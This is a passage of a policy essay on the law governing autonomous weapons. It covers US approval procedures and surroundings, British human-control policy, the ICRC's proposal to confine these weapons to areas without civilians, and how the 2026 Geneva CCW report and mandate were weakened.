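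The method also leaves out people whose presence planners cannot predict, such as drivers passing on a road. In an ordinary strike, someone watching live video may see a car coming and wait, but nobody is watching the drone's video. More fundamentally, the estimate covers civilians near the right target, not objects that the drone might mistake for a target. People normally identify the target in a separate step before the strike, whereas the drone does this by itself after launch. The commander could therefore have an estimate of 0.2 casualties for an area full of lorries that the drone is likely to mistake for launchers.

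A figure like 0.2 also looks more certain than it is. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Horowitz, presents generals who trust their dashboards too much as a greater danger than killer drones.

### The teams planned in 2022

In August 2021 an American drone crew mistook an aid worker's car in Kabul for a threat and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A year later the Pentagon published a plan for reducing civilian harm, which included creating civilian-environment teams at military commands. The teams would include intelligence staff, civil engineers and specialists in local populations, infrastructure and cities, and would help commanders understand how military action affects nearby civilians.

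Such a team would have been well placed to judge the surroundings for an autonomous weapon. It could have told the commander which farm roads carry lorries at harvest time, information that population tables and test reports don't contain. But it would not have had the power to forbid a launch.

The teams are not known to have become standard in American commands. In early 2025 the Pentagon under Hegseth moved to close both the policy office responsible for the plan and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supported it. Congress had written the centre into law, so the secretary could not close it completely by order alone.

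According to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school during the 2026 war with Iran. The school was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The error involved a fixed building, which is much easier to track than traffic. A civilian-environment team might have noticed the wrong label, but nobody can know whether it would have checked that building in time.

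### Five partial judgements

Everyone involved with the Army's drone considers its surroundings at some point, but only some of them would prevent the launch over farmland.

| Who | What they judge | Record | What would stop the launch over farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where the Army expects to use the drone | Statement of intended use | A software limit on coordinates, if the developer built one |
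| Senior officials | Whether the design accounts for risks to non-targets | Approval, not public | A new review, if the Army asked for one |
| Tester | How the drone performs on the range | Test report | More testing, if someone reported the change in time |
| Lawyer | Whether its expected use is lawful | Legal review, seldom public | A condition that had reached the crew |
| Commander | Who is near the likely targets, and whether the use fits the approval | Orders and the casualty estimate | Recognising that farmland is outside the approval |

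Under the United States procedure, no one certifies in writing that a particular place is uncluttered enough for a particular drone at a particular time. The commander, an identifiable person with the authority to refuse, comes closest to doing so. But the commander assesses harm near the target and whether the drone's use complies with the approval, and could do both properly without considering how many lorries the drone might mistake for a launcher.

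There is a good case for dividing the work, because a lawyer lacks the means to measure a sensor's error rate and a tester in New Mexico cannot observe conditions on a road on another continent. Militaries approve all their weapons in roughly this way. Horowitz regards the directive as mostly requirements that every weapon must meet.

The tester knows something about the drone's error rate and the commander knows something about the density of ambiguous objects, but no step in the procedure requires anyone to combine the two into an expected number of false attacks. This problem is specific to weapons that search for their targets. A table of tested error rates for each type of terrain, issued with the drone, would let the commander estimate that number. The directive's requirement to train commanders in a weapon's limitations is broad enough to include such a table, though it doesn't mention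 one.

Software may soon make some of the commander's judgements about surroundings. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that programs which combine sensor data and assign targets to drones should count as autonomous weapons, because they will soon be able to select and attack targets without an operator. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the Pentagon to update its definitions. If a program chose the search area and launched the drone, the judgement about surroundings would be made by software that the senior reviewers might never have examined as a weapon.

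A supplier can also try to set limits. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and its objection did not distinguish between cities and open ocean. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use", a term that also doesn't specify a location and would leave the military's own lawyers and commanders to decide where the weapons could be used.

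### Britain's "context-appropriate" involvement

The wording of British policy gives the surroundings a more explicit role. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the Ministry of Defence's position as "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Under the ministry's 2022 policy, people can exercise control through live supervision in some cases and through limits they set in advance in others. American officials have consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", which Horowitz says implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

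Under that approach, the Army's drone could be acceptable over desert with preset limits on time and area, but over farmland it might need a live link to an operator. Clutter would then be one of the stated factors that determine the amount of human control. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could support the same distinction, but the directive does not explicitly tie the phrase to context.

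Britain has not published a list of what kind of human involvement each setting requires. As a party to Additional Protocol I, it must carry out legal reviews, but its lawyers also start from an expected use. A Ministry of Defence rulebook from November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight" of military AI, so someone must still decide what is appropriate in each setting. The government also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, so it has had little occasion to explain how it would decide.

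The RAF's use of Brimstone, long before the policy, is the nearest British example of human involvement changing with the setting. Crews usually marked targets by laser, but in the strike near Sebha they relied on the missile's radar. Any collateral damage estimate for that strike would have covered civilians near the vehicles. Someone would have had to judge separately whether the radar might find anything else.

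## Proposals for an international rule on where autonomous weapons may be used

The American procedure leaves every judgement about surroundings to American officials. The ICRC wants a treaty that would allow all militaries to use autonomous weapons only in "situations where civilians or civilian objects are not present". It first proposed this condition in 2021 and repeated it in a position paper in October 2025. The 2021 proposaluses the words "such as" to introduce the condition as one example of a limit on the situations of use. In 2025 the ICRC replaced those words with "namely", which makes the condition the limit itself.

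### The whole proposal

The ICRC asks for two outright bans. One covers weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The other covers weapons that attack people directly. All other autonomous weapons would have to meet several conditions together:

- they attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships;
- they operate for a limited time, in a limited area, and make a limited number of attacks;
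- no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- a person can supervise them and switch them off in time, as far as this is feasible, and otherwise they destroy or disable themselves.

The ICRC therefore doesn't need to settle which feature led states to accept the existing weapons. Its proposal would turn four of the features offered as rival explanations into legal requirements: few civilians, objects as targets, short periods of use and human supervision. The other two, defence of a fixed place and a threat too fast for humans to respond to, would play no part in the rule.

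The condition about civilians addresses only part of the problem of clutter. The sky over Iraq in 2003 held almost no civilian aircraft, so the Patriot batteries that shot down two coalition jets would have met the condition, at least for air traffic. The limit on targets does more to address ambiguous objects, because military objectives by nature are usually easier to tell from civilian objects.

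### Present practice

The ICRC says its proposal builds on what militaries already do. It says militaries use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, or where barriers or other measures keep civilians out. The ICRC made the same statement in the October 2025 version. It gives no count and cites no source for this claim.

The statement is plausible if one counts types of weapon, since many of them are naval guns or missiles. It is probably wrong if one counts individual weapons, because mines outnumber everything else, and the ICRC says that armies have used mines much less restrictively, with unacceptable results. The C-RAM guns in Baghdad are another exception, at least when they fired automatically.

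The mention of barriers also raises a problem for the proposed rule, because an army can comply by removing civilians from an area as well as by choosing an empty one. The law of war restricts forced displacement, but a rule that permits a useful weapon only where there are no civilians gives commanders another reason to want them removed. The restricted land in Gaza shows how large such an area can become.

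### Why everything depends on activation

The ICRC starts from the principle that the law of war binds people, not machines, so a person has to decide whether an attack is lawful. Nobody decides on individual strikes after an autonomous weapon is activated, so the user has to judge all the possible strikes beforehand.

To apply the existing rules to autonomous weapons, the ICRC treats each strike as an attack that began when someone activated the weapon. It cites the 1996 mine protocol, which applies several of the rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, not when someone steps on it. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins.

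Each of the three main rules then becomes harder to follow. The rule of distinction requires the user to know that whatever triggers the weapon will be a military objective when the strike happens. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way, and the weapon may find it an hour later. If the user can reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger a weapon meant for troop carriers, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate.

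Proportionality requires the user to compare civilian harm with military advantage, and both depend on which target the weapon finds, where and when. According to the ICRC, if several loitering munitions attack the radars of one air-defence system, the user may judge the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation. Unrelated strikes need separate assessments.

Precautions are difficult because circumstances change after activation, and they change more in a large area, over a long period or near a city. The ICRC adds that the speed of an autonomous weapon does not excuse a failure to take precautions. The law may require the attacker to choose another weapon if using it is feasible and it would let a person step in to protect civilians.

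All the proposed limits reduce the possible outcomes to a number that a person can consider. Requiring that no civilians be present does this most thoroughly, because the expected civilian harm is then zero wherever the weapon strikes, and the user does not have to weigh it.

### None or few

The ICRC does not define "not present". Taken literally, the phrase means that not even one civilian is there. Suppose one shepherd is somewhere in a search area of 50 square kilometres, and the weapon's warhead kills within 20 metres. A literal rule would forbid the attack, even though the chance that the shepherd is within 20 metres of the target is about one in 40,000 if each is equally likely to be anywhere in the area.

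The words "civilian objects" make the literal reading even stricter. A road, a water pump or an empty barn is a civilian object, and most deserts contain at least one of these. Undersea cables are civilian objects too, so the same problem arises at sea.

A looser reading fits the ICRC's reasoning better. When it discusses proportionality, the ICRC says the restriction is meant to reduce the risk that civilians are within the area a strike would affect. On that reading, a civilian matters only if a strike could reach them. Older treaties suggest a third version. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, which the ICRC cites as a precedent, restricts their use within a "concentration of civilians", which does not include a lone shepherd.

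The three versions give different results for weapons like those in earlier sections:

| Weapon and place | No civilians or civilian objects in the area | None that a strike could reach | No concentration of civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-water mine far from cables and rigs | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ship's Phalanx, with a freighter 10 km away | Forbidden, if the area is what its radar covers | Allowed, since its rounds travel about 5.5 km | Allowed |
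| Search drone over farmland with a few houses | Forbidden | Forbidden, if a target could be beside a house | Allowed |
| C-RAM gun firing automatically over Baghdad | Forbidden | Forbidden, since fragments come down | Forbidden |

Negotiators who agreed on the words "not present" could therefore still disagree about the drone and the ship.

### Who must prove it, and for how long

The ICRC holds that commanders must "ensure" before an attack that every possible strike will be lawful, and that activating a weapon without knowing what could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. A commander therefore cannot justify an attack by saying they saw no civilians if they did not look for any.

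It is less clear how thoroughly the commander must check that an area is empty. The ICRC wants users to predict a weapon's effects with a reasonable degree of certainty, but it sets no such standard for this check. A day of drone footage might be enough in open desert but far too little in a village with cellars.

The burden of proof is likely to shift after a strike. If civilians die, the army can say that it saw nobody, and it will usually hold the only footage. A written finding that recorded the time, boundaries and evidence would make that claim easier to check. The ICRC's list of limits does not include such a finding.

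Under the ICRC's position, a finding must in effect hold for as long as the weapon stays active, because the user has to allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes up to the last possible strike. In an invented example, if a civilian enters an empty area at random once every ten days on average, the chance that somebody enters is 0.2% during a half-hour search, 10% during a day and 95% during a month. A finding that is sound for a drone's half-hour search would therefore be nearly worthless for a mine that stays active for a month, unless somebody kept people out.

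Supervision could keep the finding valid for longer, since a person who sees a car coming can switch the weapon off. But the ICRC requires supervision only where feasible. For a weapon that nobody can watch, such as a torpedo mine, the only safeguards would be the original finding and the self-destruct timer.

### Weapons that already defend cities

On any of the three readings, the rule would forbid automatic fire from a C-RAM gun over a city. The ICRC does not discuss this case, although it counts close-in guns as autonomous weapons and describes them as part of current practice. It also counts as autonomous weapons the active protection systems on armoured vehicles, which shoot at incoming rockets and missiles. Tanks with these systems drive through towns, where fragments from an interception can hit people in the street.

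Applied literally, the rule could leave civilians worse off. A commander would have to keep the gun switched off while rockets fell on civilians, or have a person approve each shot within seconds. If a person approved each shot, the gun would no longer be an autonomous weapon and the rule would not apply.

An exception for weapons that attack only projectiles in flight would solve most of this. The United States exempts supervised defences of this general kind from its senior review. But the exception would need to be defined carefully, because an attack drone is also a projectile of a sort and looks much more like a light aircraft than a mortar bomb does.

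### The reply that existing law is enough

Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules because they think existing law suffices, according to ThePrint. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He said the weapons had great advantages and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*).

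He did not mention empty areas, but his position leads easily to theirs. Because proportionality forbids only excessive civilian harm, the law allows some attacks that will probably kill civilians, and it makes no exception for weapons that select their own targets. A treaty that required an empty area would forbid using an autonomous weapon for some attacks that a pilot could lawfully make with a bomb.

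Schmitt and Thurnher apply the same rule in their example of the command post with five civilians nearby. But they wrote in 2013, eight years before the ICRC's proposal, so they were not responding to it.

The ICRC would answer that the pilot knows what is being attacked and can compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage, while the user of an autonomous weapon knows neither. This difference is real, but a commander can still judge proportionality by assuming the worst case, which combines the greatest civilian harm that any possible strike could cause with the smallest advantage that any could bring. If the harm is not excessive even then, every possible strike is proportionate.

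Some attacks would pass the proportionality test with civilians present if the area were sparsely populated, the warhead small and the targets valuable. The law therefore does not seem to require an empty area, although one is enough to satisfy proportionality. The ICRC partly accepts this, since it describes its limits as additional to existing law and points out that states have often restricted weapons that the general rules did not ban completely.

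Whether to adopt a stricter rule is a question of policy. The case for one is that commanders may do the worst-case calculation badly, since they would have to guess how many people are in each house and the value of a target that nobody has found yet. A "no civilians" test is cruder but harder to manipulate.

### The Geneva draft and its "defined perimeter"

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that includes the protocols on mines and incendiary weapons. An expert group open to all the treaty's parties meets in Geneva and decides by consensus. In its 2023 report, the group said that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

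From 2024 the group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was more specific about place. It called on states to operate the weapons only within "a defined perimeter" and to use them only against "military objects". The stated purpose was to "minimize the likelihood of harm to civilians or damage to civilian objects".

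| | ICRC proposal | Geneva draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the limits | Binding | States "should" apply them |
| Targets | Military objectives by nature; never people | "Military objects", with no definition |
| Area | Limited | Limited, with a "defined perimeter" |
| Civilians | Not present | Likelihood of harm minimised |
| Stopping the weapon | Supervision and a way to switch it off where feasible, otherwise self-destruction | A way to switch it off in time, self-destruction or similar, or both |

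The draft did not specify who could be inside the perimeter, so an army could draw one around a city centre and still comply with the first half of the clause. The second half required only that harm be made less likely, and an army could claim to have done that by using a slightly smaller warhead.

Another, stricter clause prohibited the use of these weapons if their effects in the circumstances of their use "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law requires. Those circumstances include the surroundings, so the clause could allow a weapon in a desert but prohibit it in a town. The term "operational environments" appeared only in a clause about testing, which recommended realistic simulations.

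The draft's description of autonomous weapons also allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so states could later have exempted existing defensive guns such as C-RAM without adding an exception to the rule on where the weapons may be used.

### What the final report lost

UNODA lists three texts after the December one: a new rolling text from 5 June 2026 and two drafts of the final report, dated 7 July and 3 September. Before the last session, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper that urged the group to keep the existing elements. Its summary names two additions, a ban on weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature, but does not mention the absence of civilians. The ICRC may have thought the draft's limits on area were a good enough start, or that it had no chance of winning the stricter limit.

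The session was due to end on Friday 4 September. The report was still unfinished that evening, so the chair proposed to "stop the clock" and continue, a United Nations transcript shows. The group adopted the report in the early hours of Saturday. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and design and development. It also narrowed the scope from international law as a whole to the law of war.

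According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Washington Post reported that the two countries had also removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The Xinhua correspondent 谭 (2026) summarizes the same report more fully in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, describing a closed meeting where the Americans and Russians, each with about ten lawyers, made changes faster than small delegations could follow. The Pentagon's own 2023 directive contains provisions similar to several that the two countries removed.

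None of these accounts lists the perimeter clause among the deletions, which is weak evidence that it survived. Whether or not it did, the loss of "predictability" and "reliability" matters, because certifying that a place is clear enough requires knowing how often the weapon mistakes one thing for another there. A perimeter limits where an unpredictable weapon makes mistakes but gives little indication of how many it will make.

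In den Bosch stressed to the preparatory meeting that the report still required people to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it wanted to use the result as the basis for treaty negotiations.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The decision on negotiations fell to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The convention has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, as reported in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

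The most detailed account of the week is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter article that is openly critical of both countries and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. It describes how the proposed mandate changed:

| When | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
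| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

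The states agreed on the last version on 21 November. Russia had reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold says the United States also worked to weaken the text. A dozen states had instead wanted a binding protocol within one year.

The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, presented the result more favourably. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he says that work on the instrument over the next two years should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate. The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

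The new mandate does not rule out a limit on where these weapons may operate, but the states removed the word "restriction", which would have covered such a limit. If the instrument mainly codifies existing law, as Friday's proposal suggested, it is unlikely to confine the weapons to areas without civilians, because existing law allows proportionate harm to civilians.

A state can want a binding treaty without wanting the ICRC's condition in it, so the counts of supporters are weak evidence of support for this limit. At the September meeting, Britain asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, and China supported continuing to develop rules through consensus. Austria called for a protocol that would separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. None of the three mentioned the surroundings in which the weapons would operate.

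Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to make them outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines. Most states found the 1996 mine protocol, with its rules on fencing and monitoring, too weak for these mines and banned them in a separate treaty a year later. Russia has called discussion of autonomous weapons in other forums counterproductive. A separate treaty could include the ICRC's limit, since no single state could veto it, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out, as they did from the mine ban.
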